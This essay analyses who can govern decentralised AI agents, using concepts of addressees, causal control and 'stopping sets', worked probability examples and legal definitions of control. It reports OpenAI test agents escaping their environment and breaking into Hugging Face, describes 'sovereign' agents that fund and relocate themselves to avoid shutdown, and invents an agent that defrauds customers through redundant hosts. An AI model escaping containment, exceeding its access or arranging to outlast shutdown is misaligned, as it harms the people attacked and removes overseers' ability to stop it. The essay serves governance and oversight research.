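# Who can be governed when an AI system is decentralised: demands, control and the running system

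## What governing a party requires, and how decentralised AI can remove it

AI governance steers how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies, technical standards and court orders. In nearly all of it, a regulator or court tells a developer, deployer or operator what to do and relies on that party to make the AI system behave accordingly. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, find this assumption in the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the scaling policy of the AI company Anthropic.

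Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, two members of the US Congress, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. This requirement makes sense only if the government can find the developer and the developer can still reach the system.

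Decentralised AI can remove either requirement. The term covers AI whose model, training, hosting, software, identity or ownership is divided among several parties, none of whom controls the whole. For example, an anonymous programmer can download a free model, run it on computers rented from strangers, and give the resulting program its own money to pay the rent. In *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, Hu, Rong and Tay (2025) asked who could govern such a system. Hu and Rong (2026) later distinguished two problems: sometimes nobody can find a responsible party, and sometimes the responsible party is before a court but cannot change what the software does.

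A party through which someone hopes to govern an AI system needs two capacities. First, it must be able to receive a normative demand, meaning a rule, order, request or threat whose sender expects the recipient to understand it and act on it. An addressee is a person, organisation or group that a sender can reach with such a demand and that can respond. Second, the party needs causal control, which is the power to take an available action that reliably changes what the running system does within the time that matters. A developer who threw away the only administrator key lacks causal control because no action is available. If a developer's shutdown command reaches only half the copies, the action is available but not reliable. A group that needs a fortnight to hold a vote lacks control over a fraud that will be over by morning, because it can't act in time.

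*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) takes up a similar distinction that Stephen Krasner, a scholar of international relations, drew for states. Krasner defines authority as a mutually recognised right to do certain things. A party can exercise control by force or technical means without any such right. A court may have undoubted authority over a programmer who has no control over the program, while a thief who has copied the programmer's keys can control the program without any authority.

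### The conditions for governing by address

Hu and Rong's name for governing through demands is "normative address". They list four things that it presupposes:

1. Identifiability: there is a person or organisation whom a regulator can instruct, license or punish over the system's behaviour.
2. Detectability: somebody can observe and document whether that party complies.
3. Jurisdictional authority: some governing body has legitimate authority over the party.
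4. Responsiveness: the party can understand the demand, weigh the consequences and change its own behaviour, and its doing so is enough to change the behaviour of the system.

Decentralised technology makes all four requirements harder to meet. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Courts have tried to serve papers on the unknown owners of blockchain accounts by sending a digital token to the account. The token may deliver the message, but the court still does not know whom to fine. Hardware that hides a program even from the machine's owner prevents inspection. Operators can also leave a jurisdiction, and Hu and Rong give the example of Bitcoin miners who moved their machines abroad after China banned mining in 2021.

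The fourth condition, responsiveness, combines two things, and a party can have one without the other. It must be able to understand an order and decide to obey, which depends on the party itself, and its obedience must change something, which depends on the software and the machines. Separating them gives the two capacities. A party is an addressee if it is identifiable and meets the first half of responsiveness, and it has causal control if it meets the second half.

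Detectability and jurisdiction are different because they describe the governor's position. A company in one country that can switch off its system at once has both capacities, even if a court in another country cannot make it use them. A treaty can extend a court's jurisdiction, and an inspection regime can help a regulator detect more, but neither gives anyone power over code that nobody can change.

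Hu and Rong call the failure an accountability gap when no one can identify an addressee, and an incapacitation gap when the addressee is known but cannot alter the running system. The second name echoes a traditional aim of criminal punishment, making an offender unable to offend again. They argue that either gap is enough to defeat governance by address.

That is right if the demand is "change what this system is doing now", but it seems too strong for other demands. A known developer who has lost control of a program can still pay compensation, hand over documents, warn users or hold back the next version. Whether there is an incapacitation gap therefore depends on the demand, and a regulator cannot tell whether there is one until it has decided what to demand.

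### Responsibility and control

The best-known philosophical account of what makes an organisation answerable is in Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), which sets three conditions. The party must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad (normative significance), have the understanding and evidence to judge the options (judgmental capacity), and have the control required to choose between them (relevant control). *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes the conditions under these names.

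List and Pettit asked whether a group could be responsible over and above its members. The sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987 shows why they cared about the question. Nearly two hundred people died, and an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that fitted the harm. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that the company itself could have been held responsible. A well-organised company has procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on that judgement, so outsiders can challenge it with reasons. Pettit calls such a party "conversable".

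By contrast, List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that a random crowd, such as pedestrians whose uncoordinated movements cause a stampede, probably meets none of the conditions. The people around a decentralised AI project may resemble the company or the crowd. A foundation with a board and a voting procedure is plausibly conversable, while several hundred strangers who have each modified a copy of the same program are much more like the pedestrians.

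List and Pettit's conditions overlap with Hu and Rong's, but they require control over different things. List and Pettit require control over one's own choice at the time of choosing, while Hu and Rong require control over a running system at the time of the demand. A programmer who publishes unalterable code has full control over the decision to publish, and may deserve blame for it, but has no control over what the code does a year later. A hosting company that discovers a stranger's harmful program on its servers has done nothing wrong, but can stop the program in minutes. A regulator who looks for the guilty party can therefore miss the party who is able to help.

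The same conditions also distinguish two gaps that are easily confused. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there is a "responsibility gap" because the makers of learning machines cannot predict what their machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In that gap the maker is known, and the dispute is over whether the maker's ignorance is an excuse (List thinks that unpredictability alone is not). In Hu and Rong's accountability gap, there may be no identifiable maker.

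List sees no barrier in principle to the AI system being its own addressee, though he did not claim that any existing system qualified. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only where the system, or a legal representative who takes over responsibility for it, meets the conditions. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Dai argues that AI systems fail List and Pettit's test because a system may represent complex moral judgements and still lack the control to act on them.

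The more immediate problem with applying List's proposal to decentralised AI is that a permit needs an applicant, and an anonymous deployer will not apply. If a representative does come forward, there is someone to fine or claim compensation from, but the representative may have no more power over the running program than anyone else.

### The six layers of decentralised AI

Decentralisation comes in degrees. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based projects, describes a decentralised AI system as a network of participants with no central coordinator. "Miners" supply data, computing power or training, validators check their contributions, and delegators back either group with money. The survey looks at five aspects: where the data stay, who provides the computing, who owns the model, how the system pays contributors and who decides on changes. A project qualifies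 if it is decentralised in some or all of these respects, so readers can infer little from the label alone about whether anyone can stop the system. For example, a project could qualify by keeping its training data scattered among thousands of contributors, even if one company served the finished model from its own computers.

Hu and Rong choose their six layers (model, training, compute, harness, identity and ownership) with governance in mind. Each layer ranges from control by a single party to control by no party.

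The model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests. The maker of an open-weight model instead publishes them, as Meta has done with Llama and Alibaba with Qwen, so anyone can copy, change and run the model. Altered versions appear within days on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The original maker is still easy to find but cannot recall the copies.

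Training a large model from scratch has required enormous clusters of processors, which only a few identifiable companies own. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples, takes far less, and an individual can do it on a single graphics processor without any cloud provider knowing. In the most decentralised case, strangers train a model together over the internet. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that a network open to anyone improved by reinforcement learning, and Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model initially trained by participants who did not need to trust one another. They borrow the phrase "No-Off Problem" for the consequence that no participant can halt a collectively trained model alone.

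Compute is the hardware on which the model runs. A cloud company knows its customers and can disconnect them, but a desktop computer such as a Mac Mini can run a compressed model of 27 billion parameters without any cloud company seeing it. Permissionless compute markets, often called DePIN (for "decentralised physical infrastructure networks"), let anyone offer or rent computing power. In these markets, which include Akash and io.net, a protocol matches the two sides instead of a company. Some of these networks add a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. A TEE can also prove cryptographically that the code inside it matches an expected version. This process, called remote attestation, allows a user to trust a program on a stranger's machine.

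A model alone only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, memory, tools and limits. This makes the model an agent, a program that pursues tasks by taking actions. OpenAI controls the harness of ChatGPT, but anyone can make a separate version (a "fork") of an open-source harness such as ElizaOS and change its limits within hours. According to Hu and Rong, a deployed agent's behaviour depends more on the harness than on the model, so one model can drive thousands of agents that behave differently.

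Identity is the layer that most directly affects whether an addressee can be found. Identification ranges from a provider having checked the customer's documents to a blockchain address being the only name, which an investigator may or may not be able to connect with a person. This layer also affects who controls the money. Whoever holds a blockchain wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, controls its funds. In a self-custodial wallet, no bank or exchange holds the key on the owner's behalf. If the agent's own software holds the key and the agent earns income, it can pay for its own computing, and cutting off the deployer's funds no longer stops it.

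Hu and Rong use "ownership" to mean the power to override. One company may hold this power, or several people may share it through a multisig wallet, which acts only when enough of them sign, or through a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members typically vote with tokens they hold. It can also belong to nobody, usually through a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written unless it was designed to be changeable. The contract's author therefore decides whether it can be changed, and an outsider can often check that choice.

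Hu and Rong claim that governance can fail even if no single layer is fully decentralised, because partial decentralisation compounds across the layers. But a running agent depends on several layers at once, so a party that controls any indispensable layer can stop it. An agent with an open-weight model, a forked harness and its own wallet still stops running if the only cloud company hosting it closes the account.

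Hu and Rong answer that someone can respond to pressure by redeploying the agent on private hardware or a permissionless market. This is true of some agents, but it requires a person or program ready to move the agent in time, with a copy of its memory and access to its keys. Whether an agent can be stopped seems to depend mainly on how quickly it can replace each part it would lose, and only secondarily on how many of its layers are decentralised. One can then look for a stopping set, a smallest group of parties that could stop the system by acting together.

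### Four combinations of the two capacities

Each capacity can be present or absent independently of the other, so there are four cases. The rows below concern the people who made or deployed the system, and the columns concern anyone at all.

| | Some party can stop the running system | No party can stop it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or deployer is known | A laboratory that runs its own agents, such as OpenAI in July 2026 | The developer of a program fixed on a blockchain, such as Tornado Cash |
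| Developer or deployer is unknown | A stranger's agent on an ordinary company's server | An anonymous agent in sealed hardware on a permissionless market, holding its own keys |

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company contained them. After a security alert on 19 July, staff began stopping the evaluation runs. On 20 July they linked the activity to the break-in, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its involvement. It also quarantined the parameters of the model behind most of the attack.

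The agents had reached the open internet, but their parameters had never left OpenAI's hardware. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on the incident, notes that someone could, as a last resort, have cut the power to the machines. The essay calls the agents rogue but not sovereign. It borrows four traits of sovereignty from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors: the agent decides what to do, obtains and pays for its own resources, can move between infrastructure providers, and adapts its behaviour and tools. Of these, the ability to move would have taken away OpenAI's control. The essay predicts that truly sovereign agents will appear sooner or later. The July incident does not support that forecast, since these agents made no attempt to copy themselves elsewhere.

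For a few days the same incident also belonged in the lower left of the table. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by autonomous agents, and it did not know whose they were. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help in revoking stolen credentials, Hugging Face answered that it had already revoked them. It had shut the agents out with no known deployer to complain to. But it controlled only its own systems, and the agents kept running at OpenAI until OpenAI stopped them. IT Brew reports that Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security recommends much the same division of labour to companies in general, with each controlling its own agents and keeping other people's out.

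The dates also show that the two capacities are not sufficient. From 16 to 19 July OpenAI could have received a demand and carried it out, but nobody outside knew to send one, and OpenAI's staff had not yet realised that the attackers were their own agents. Detectability, the second of Hu and Rong's conditions, was missing even though the system was highly centralised.

The lower-left case is less stable than it looks in the table. If an ordinary hosting company can stop a stranger's agent, and a court can find that company, then the court has someone it can order to stop the agent, even though the company did not write or launch it. That closes the accountability gap for stopping the agent, but the gap may be as wide as before when it comes to punishing someone or compensating a victim.

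On the right-hand side, Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that obscures who paid whom, kept operating after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison. Pure examples of the last case are harder to find. Hu and Rong describe one by combining the far end of every layer. They illustrate it with a working system, Spore.fun, whose agents launch further agents, though it had human deployers at the start.

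### Deterrence and control

Once a system's place in the table is clear, there are two broad ways to act on it. Deterrence-based governance changes what people decide to do by threatening or imposing consequences, such as a fine for running an unregistered agent. Control-based governance alters the system, or the infrastructure it depends on, to change what the system can do. An example is a compute network that will not start an agent without a verifiable identifier.

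Deterrence is only one way of addressing a party. A licensing rule requires a developer to apply before proceeding, a certification scheme requires it to submit to a test, and an injunction orders it to do or stop doing something specific. Penalties usually back these instruments, but a willing party may comply without thinking of them, and a regulator can send an order or a request to someone who has done nothing wrong and whom it has no reason to threaten. Evidence that punishment fails to deter therefore does not show that every form of address fails.

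A rule is not control-based just because its subject is technical. Hu and Rong give the example of "privacy by design" in the European Union's data protection law, which instructs a person to build privacy into a product. If there is no such person, or the person can no longer change the product, the rule has no effect on the running system.

Hu and Rong connect the contrast to the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern conduct that exists without them, as speed limits govern driving, while constitutive rules determine what counts as a move at all, as the rules of chess do. On a blockchain, a payment that breaks the protocol's rules does not go through, so no one has to catch or punish the payer. Hu and Rong favour governing decentralised AI in this second way because it works even if nothing on the receiving end understands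 the rules, as a crash barrier stops a driver who cannot read road signs.

Somebody still has to build the barrier. Hu and Rong accept that ordinary demands can reach the people behind the infrastructure, and that institutions would have to press them to act. Control-based governance thus tends to begin with a demand on someone further from the harm than the deployer and perhaps unaware of it. A single court order can serve as both demand and control if it requires a hosting company to cut off computing power to the agent on its server.

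A regulator can use either approach, or both, with a laboratory that runs its own agents. A known developer of unstoppable software can still respond to threats, but only by changing what they still control, such as what they publish next. If the deployer is unknown but the host is an ordinary company, control through the host is quicker. If the deployer is anonymous and no host can act alone, the regulator can only turn to the chip makers, blockchain maintainers and compute networks that provide the infrastructure the agent needs to run.

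## Stating what must change and how much control is enough

Whether somebody controls an AI agent depends on what has to change and how soon. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong first ask who can intervene when something must stop, change or end, but they define sovereignty more narrowly, as the practical absence of anyone who can override a system's continued existence alone. A party that cannot end an agent may still be able to freeze its money or block its messages.

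Two of Hu and Rong's cases show how control can differ between parts of an agent. Truth Terminal was an AI-run account on the social network X, which the researcher Andy Ayrey started as performance art. It obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and a token launched by its supporters peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. X could have suspended the account at any time, which would have stopped the agent from posting there but not affected its Bitcoin. Freysa was an experiment in which people tried to talk an agent into releasing a prize fund. Nobody could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it, but Hu and Rong note that its independence was limited to the prize fund.

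### Five kinds of change

A regulator or court could want any of the following:

- to stop one instance, meaning one running copy of the agent;
- to stop all copies, including any that would start up later;
- to change the agent's behaviour while leaving it running, by altering its instructions, tools or limits;
- to cut off its resources, such as money, computing power or accounts;
- to limit its effects, by protecting the people and systems it acts on.

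The party that can limit a system's effects may not be the one that can stop or change the system. In the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face could limit the effects on its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. Sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced its traffic but left its code unchanged, so an observer could call them a success or a failure depending on whether the target was the traffic or the code.

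The target must also specify what should stay the same. Ross, in *Causal Control*, explains why doctors say that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and don't list the presence of oxygen as a cause. Removing oxygen would end the scurvy only by killing the patient. Doctors care about the contrast between living patients with the disease and living patients without it, and only vitamin C gives control over that contrast. Similarly, an electricity company could stop an agent by cutting the power to a data centre, but this would also stop every other customer's programs in the building. If the target is "this agent off and everything else running", the company has no control over it.

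Finally, a target needs a deadline. Without one, a regulator will tend to overestimate how many parties can help, by counting some who could only withhold next month's rent, which may be too late.

### A test for control

The philosopher James Woodward holds that one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. His account suggests a test for governance, under which a party controls an outcome if some action it could take would change the outcome, given how other people and the system would respond.

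"Intervening" has a strict meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on an intervention that changes X in order to find out whether X affects Y:

1. The intervention alone sets the value of X.
2. It affects Y only through X.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those that change because X did.

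Suppose X is whether a hosting company runs an agent, and Y is whether the agent's fraud continues. A court orders the company to switch the agent off, newspapers report the order, and the frightened deployer shuts down every copy elsewhere. The fraud stops, but the host could not have stopped it. This breaks the second condition, much as a placebo effect can make a useless drug look effective. A regulator who credited the host would send it the next order too, and the fraud would continue. Or suppose that hosts close the accounts of customers who don't pay, and an agent runs out of money. The lack of money then causes both the closed account and the end of the fraud, which breaks the third condition.

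Backups are harder to deal with. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from genetics in which one group of genes produces a trait, and if a researcher disables it, a second group becomes active and produces the same trait. The researcher shows that the first group plays a causal role by holding the second group inactive and varying the first. In Woodward's terms, the first group is a direct cause of the trait because it makes a difference to the trait when everything else stays fixed, but it is not a net cause because disabling it leaves the trait unchanged once the backup has responded.

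An agent with a spare host has the same structure. The first host is running the program, and an investigator reconstructing the fraud would be right to include it. But switching it off doesn't stop the program if the spare takes over. Governance needs net causes, because a regulator usually cannot keep the spare from taking over while it deals with the first host. The test therefore includes how other people and the system respond.

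The test is also narrower than Woodward's because, for governance, the action must be one that the party can take. Woodward allows interventions that no human could perform, because otherwise nobody could say that the moon's gravity causes the tides.

Being able to act is different from being willing. A host that would defy a court order still has control over its servers. Its willingness to comply matters when the regulator estimates how likely an order is to work.

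Control also varies in quality. Woodward's *Causation in biology* (2010) distinguishes stability, which is whether a causal relationship survives a change in background conditions, from specificity, which is how closely particular causes match particular effects. Ross likewise requires control over a disease to be specific, probable and stable. A hosting company can switch an instance on or off, which is enough to stop it but too crude to correct the agent's behaviour. The company's control may also be unstable if it would end once the agent found a second host.

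How much control is enough depends on the harm, so a regulator has to decide what chance of failure it can tolerate in each case. A 20% chance of failing to stop a nuisance within a month may be acceptable, but the same chance of failing to stop an attack on a hospital is not.

### Stopping sets

The test gives an odd result when a system needs several people to act. Suppose that two people must both refuse a payment to block it. The first has control only if the second is going to refuse, because only then does the first person's choice decide the outcome. Asking whether the pair has control is more useful.

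Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, give a formal definition that fits. For a policymaker who wants to change an undesirable situation, a set of changes counts as an intervention if the situation holds now, making all the changes would end it, and making only some of them would not. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw is a cause of the breakage, but preventing it would not save the bottle, because Billy's rock would then hit, so the intervention is to stop both throws.

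A stopping set is this kind of intervention, with parties in place of variables. It is "smallest" in the sense that it needs all its members, so an agent may have one stopping set with three members and another with one.

Reliability engineers call the same idea a "minimal cut set", meaning a group of components that brings down a system if all of them fail, but not if only some of them do. They list the cut sets of a power station or an aircraft to protect it against those failures. The calculation is the same for a regulator who wants to bring the system down, except that the components are people, who can refuse, negotiate or warn one another.

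### An invented agent

Suppose an agent runs a small crypto-asset exchange. Customers visit a website and swap one asset for another through a smart contract, which carries out a swap only at a price the agent has signed. The agent has begun to quote false prices to inexperienced customers, which costs them $10,000 a day.

Three unrelated companies each host a copy of the agent's software. Only one copy is active, and if it goes down, another takes over within minutes. The hosts can switch the program off but cannot rewrite it. The agent's fees go into a wallet, and any payment from it needs signatures from two of three people. The agent has prepaid all three companies for 30 days of hosting. An unknown person holds an upgrade key and could use it to replace both the agent's software and the smart contract.

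| What must change | Smallest groups that can do it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the active copy | The company hosting it | At once, but another copy takes over |
| Stop every copy | All three hosts, or the keyholder | At once |
| Stop every copy | Any two signers | When the prepaid hosting runs out |
| Make the agent quote true prices | The keyholder | At once |
| Cut off its money | Any two signers | At once |
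| Reduce the number of victims | The website's operator | At once, for customers with no other way in |

The unknown keyholder appears to have the most power and is the only party who can correct the prices. But no one can send that person a demand, so a regulator has to work with the others.

Suppose each host would comply with an order with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all three comply, which is necessary to stop the agent within a day, is 0.8³, or 0.512. If ten companies had copies, the chance would fall to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. On average eight of the ten would comply, but customers would notice no difference. For a 90% chance of stopping the agent, each host would have to comply with probability 0.965 if there were three hosts, or 0.990 if there were ten.

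The signers comply by withholding their signatures. A payment needs two signatures out of three, so two refusals block it. If each signer complies with probability 0.6, independently, the chance that exactly two comply is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, and the chance that all three do is 0.216. The chance that the payment is blocked is the sum of these, 0.648.

That is better than the 0.512 for the hosts because the signers can succeed even if one of them refuses, although each signer is less likely to cooperate than each host. But the signers' action stops the agent only when the prepaid hosting runs out, and by then the customers have lost another $300,000.

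The regulator can send both sets of orders on the first day. The agent then keeps running after 30 days only if both routes fail, so the chance of having stopped it by then is 1 − (0.488 × 0.352), or 0.828. The same orders to the same six parties have about an even chance of working within a day.

### What breaks the sums

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each party decides independently. But hosting companies read the same news, belong to the same trade bodies and may consult the same lawyers. If one decides an order is unlawful, the others are more likely to refuse too.

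When a plan needs every host to comply, a tendency for hosts to make the same decision can help the regulator. If the three hosts each comply with probability 0.8 and always decide alike, the probability that all three comply is 0.8, compared with 0.512 if they decide independently. With ten hosts, it rises from 0.107 to 0.8.

Correlation does more harm to backup plans. Suppose there is an even chance that the case becomes a political cause. If it does not, each host complies with certainty and each signer with probability 0.9. If it does, these probabilities fall to 0.6 for each host and 0.3 for each signer. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.6. The chance that all three hosts comply rises from 0.512 to 0.608, but the chance of stopping the agent by either route after 30 days falls from 0.828 to 0.693, because the signers are least likely to help when the hosts have refused.

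The averages alone allow a wide range of answers. If each host complies four times in five, the chance that all three comply together can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on how their decisions are related. For two or more of the signers, the range is 0.4 to 0.9. A regulator should therefore distrust any single figure, and would often learn more by finding out whether something links the hosts' decisions, such as a shared lawyer, than by refining its estimate for each host.

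The other problem is more serious because it changes the list of stopping sets, not just their probabilities. If the agent can rent a stranger's machine on a permissionless compute market, the three hosts are no longer a stopping set. All of them could obey within the hour and the agent would keep running on a fourth machine.

Whether this defeats the regulator depends on whether the agent needs money from its wallet to get the fourth machine. If the machine's owner wants payment in advance, the agent needs two signatures to spend from the wallet. The three hosts and any two signers then form a stopping set of five. They can stop the agent at once, because the hosts remove the existing copies and the signers prevent a new one. The chance that all three hosts and at least two signers do so is 0.512 × 0.648, or 0.332. If a sympathiser offers the machine free, or the agent has a little money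 outside the wallet, the only stopping set left is the unknown keyholder.

Experts may disagree about whether the agent can move. Alrajeh and colleagues propose that a policymaker merge the experts' causal models where they are compatible, and otherwise give each candidate model a probability based on how much she trusts the experts behind it. Suppose the regulator gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that the agent cannot rent a new machine and 0.3 to the view that it can, for a fee. Orders to the hosts alone then have a 0.358 chance of stopping it within a day. Adding orders to the signers raises the chance to 0.458. A regulator who relied only on the expert who thinks the agent cannot rent a new machine would have seen no point in ordering the signers to act, because on that view they could do nothing within a day.

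Alrajeh and colleagues consider only models without loops, in which no effect feeds back into its own cause. An agent that notices a shutdown and moves seems to create such a loop. An analyst can avoid this by dating the variables, so that "running on Monday" and "running on Tuesday" are separate, but then has to decide how many days to include and what the agent will have learned by each.

### Counting parties and measuring their power

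The size of a stopping set resembles the Nakamoto coefficient, a number well known among blockchain researchers. Srinivasan and Lee, who named it in *Quantifying Decentralization*, list the subsystems a blockchain needs, such as its miners and the software they run. In each subsystem, they count parties from the largest share down until the combined share reaches 51%. The coefficient for the whole blockchain is the lowest of these counts.

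They preferred this to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, because inequality does not show how many parties an attacker would need to control. In their example, a blockchain relies on 1,000 unequal exchanges and on ten miners who are somewhat less unequal. An attacker might need to control either 57 exchanges or only three miners, yet judging by the Gini coefficient would identify the exchanges as the weak point.

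The result depends heavily on what one counts as essential. In 2017, Srinivasan and Lee gave both Bitcoin and Ethereum a coefficient of 1, because most of the computers on each network ran a single program. They said Bitcoin would also score 1 if one counted countries, since a Chinese crackdown would affect more than half of its mining. When China banned mining, the miners moved abroad. A count of who holds what today cannot predict such a move, so the test for control includes responses.

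The 51% threshold is also a choice. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025), a survey, makes the threshold depend on the system and the attack being analysed. Halataei (2026), in *How Many Keys Must a Quantum Computer Break*, shows how much the choice matters on networks where "validators" vote on each block of transactions in proportion to the money they have deposited. An attacker with more than a third of the vote can prevent blocks from becoming final, one with more than half can decide which of two competing versions prevails, and one with more than two thirds can finalise anything. The Cosmos Hub network had 180 validators in November 2026. Three of their keys were enough to prevent blocks from becoming final, eight to decide between competing versions, and 16 to finalise anything.

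Halataei also shows that the measure of control depends on the unit counted. Ethereum limited each key to a deposit of 32 ether, its currency, until 2025, when it raised the limit to 2,048. As operators have merged their deposits, the number of keys needed to pass one third has fallen from about 465,000 to 7,682, though the operators are the same. Someone stealing keys with a quantum computer should count keys, because each must be broken separately, while a regulator writing to operators should count operators, because one decision by an operator moves all its keys. In either case, blocking a whole network to stop one agent would disrupt every other program on it.

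For the invented agent, the coefficient would be 1, because the keyholder alone is enough to stop it. That figure is correct but of little use to the regulator, because nobody can find the keyholder. The regulator has a much better chance with the three hosts, even though they are a larger group. A list of stopping sets shows who is in each set, so the regulator can choose the one it is most likely to persuade.

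Two other criticisms of the coefficient also apply here. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) points out that it contains no information about anyone outside the smallest group, which the regulator needs if a member of that group refuses. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) objects that such measures leave out the dependencies between the parties. If all three hosts rented space in one data centre, its owner would be a stopping set of one, but a table of the hosts' market shares would not show this. A list of stopping sets can include the owner, but only if the analyst has checked who the hosts rent from.

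Voting-power indices come closer to measuring what each party contributes. The lawyer John Banzhaf developed one in the 1960s from a case in Nassau County, New York, whose governing board had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 votes to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass it, and no combination without two of them could. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change a result, and had no more power than the members with two.

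A party's Banzhaf index is the proportion of all possible combinations of the other parties in which adding that party would change the result. This equals the party's chance of being decisive if each of the others decided by tossing a coin. The table applies this idea to stopping the invented agent, without the permissionless market. The last two columns replace the coin tosses with the compliance rates assumed above and assume that the keyholder does nothing.

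| Chance of being decisive | Coin tosses, one day | Coin tosses, after 30 days | Assumed rates, one day | Assumed rates, after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keyholder | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.488 | 0.172 |
| Each host | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.640 | 0.225 |
| Each signer | 0 | 0.219 | 0 | 0.234 |

If compliance is decided by coin toss, the keyholder is seven times as powerful as a host over one day. With the assumed compliance rates, each host is more likely to be decisive than the keyholder, because the other two hosts will probably comply and the third will then determine the outcome. Extra effort that raises one host's compliance from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.064 to the chance of stopping the agent within a day, a tenth of the 0.640 in the table. The same effort directed at a signer adds nothing within a day.

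The calculation still treats the parties as independent. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (2025) similarly criticises the Nakamoto coefficient for assuming that validators do not collude, when real ones may.

### Where the law has drawn the line

Legislators and courts have already had to define control over decentralised software, mostly for crypto-assets. They were usually deciding who needs a licence or whose property the state may block, so their definitions do not always identify the parties who could stop a system.

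The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has the broadest test. Its 2021 guidance does not treat the software itself as a regulated provider. But people who provide or actively facilitate a service may count as regulated providers if they keep "control or sufficient influence" over it, even if the service appears decentralised. The FATF suggests looking for power over the assets or the protocol, a continuing relationship with users, profit from the service, and the ability to set or change its parameters. A person may still have control even if they need other people's signatures to act.

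On this test, the invented agent's keyholder is the obvious candidate and would probably count as a provider if they ran the exchange as a business. The signers are a less clear case. They have joint power over the fees but never hold the customers' assets, so a national regulator would want to know whether they profit and what else they do. The hosts would fall outside the test because the FATF does not aim at companies that only supply infrastructure, such as cloud storage. Excluding the hosts is sensible for licensing, but they are the only identified parties who can stop the agent within a day. Where nobody with enough influence can be found, the FATF suggests that countries could require a regulated intermediary to take part, but this would be hard to impose on software that is already running.

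According to recital 22 of the European Union's regulation on markets in crypto-assets (MiCA), the regulation should not apply to services provided in a "fully decentralised" manner without any intermediary, but it should apply to partly decentralised services that some person provides or controls. The regulation does not define "fully decentralised", and a recital guides interpretation but is not itself binding.

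The invented exchange would have difficulty qualifying for the exclusion because someone can rewrite it and identifiable people must approve its spending. If the regulation covers it, it needs authorisation, and no one has applied. Its customers would then be using an unauthorised service, and the authorities would not know who was responsible for the breach. If the keyholder destroyed the key and the signers gave the agent control of the wallet, the exchange would have a better claim to be fully decentralised. The exclusion would then apply just as the agent became harder to stop, though the three hosts could still switch it off.

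In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court considered software that could not be altered. Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the Treasury's sanctions on it, which relied on a 1977 statute that allows the president to block property in which a foreign national has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts were not property because nobody could own them. No one could change them or stop others from using them. The developers had lost the power to update the code after a procedure involving more than a thousand volunteers. The court left it to Congress to update the statute.

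The ruling concerned only contracts that nobody can alter. The invented agent's smart contract has an upgrade key, so its keyholder could not rely on *Van Loon*, and the money in the fee wallet is property on any view. If the keyholder destroyed the key, the contract would resemble those in the case. But the contract carries out swaps only at prices the agent has signed, and the agent runs on three companies' servers, so those companies could still stop the exchange. Even when nobody can alter a contract, somebody may be able to stop the service that depends on it.

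In the United States, the most detailed definitions are in the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital-asset markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025. The House text is not binding unless it becomes law, and Senate committees have drafted their own versions. Under the House version, a blockchain system is "mature", and qualifies for lighter treatment, only if no person or group under common control controls it. A person or group has control if it can unilaterally make material changes to how the system works or to its rules, or if it can direct 20% or more of the votes. As Nassau County's experience suggests, a fixed share is a rough guide, because a holder with 20% of the votes has no power if somebody else has 51%.

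A separate 2025 House bill, the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, would protect developers and service providers from being treated as money transmitters unless they can carry out transactions with users' assets without anyone else's approval.

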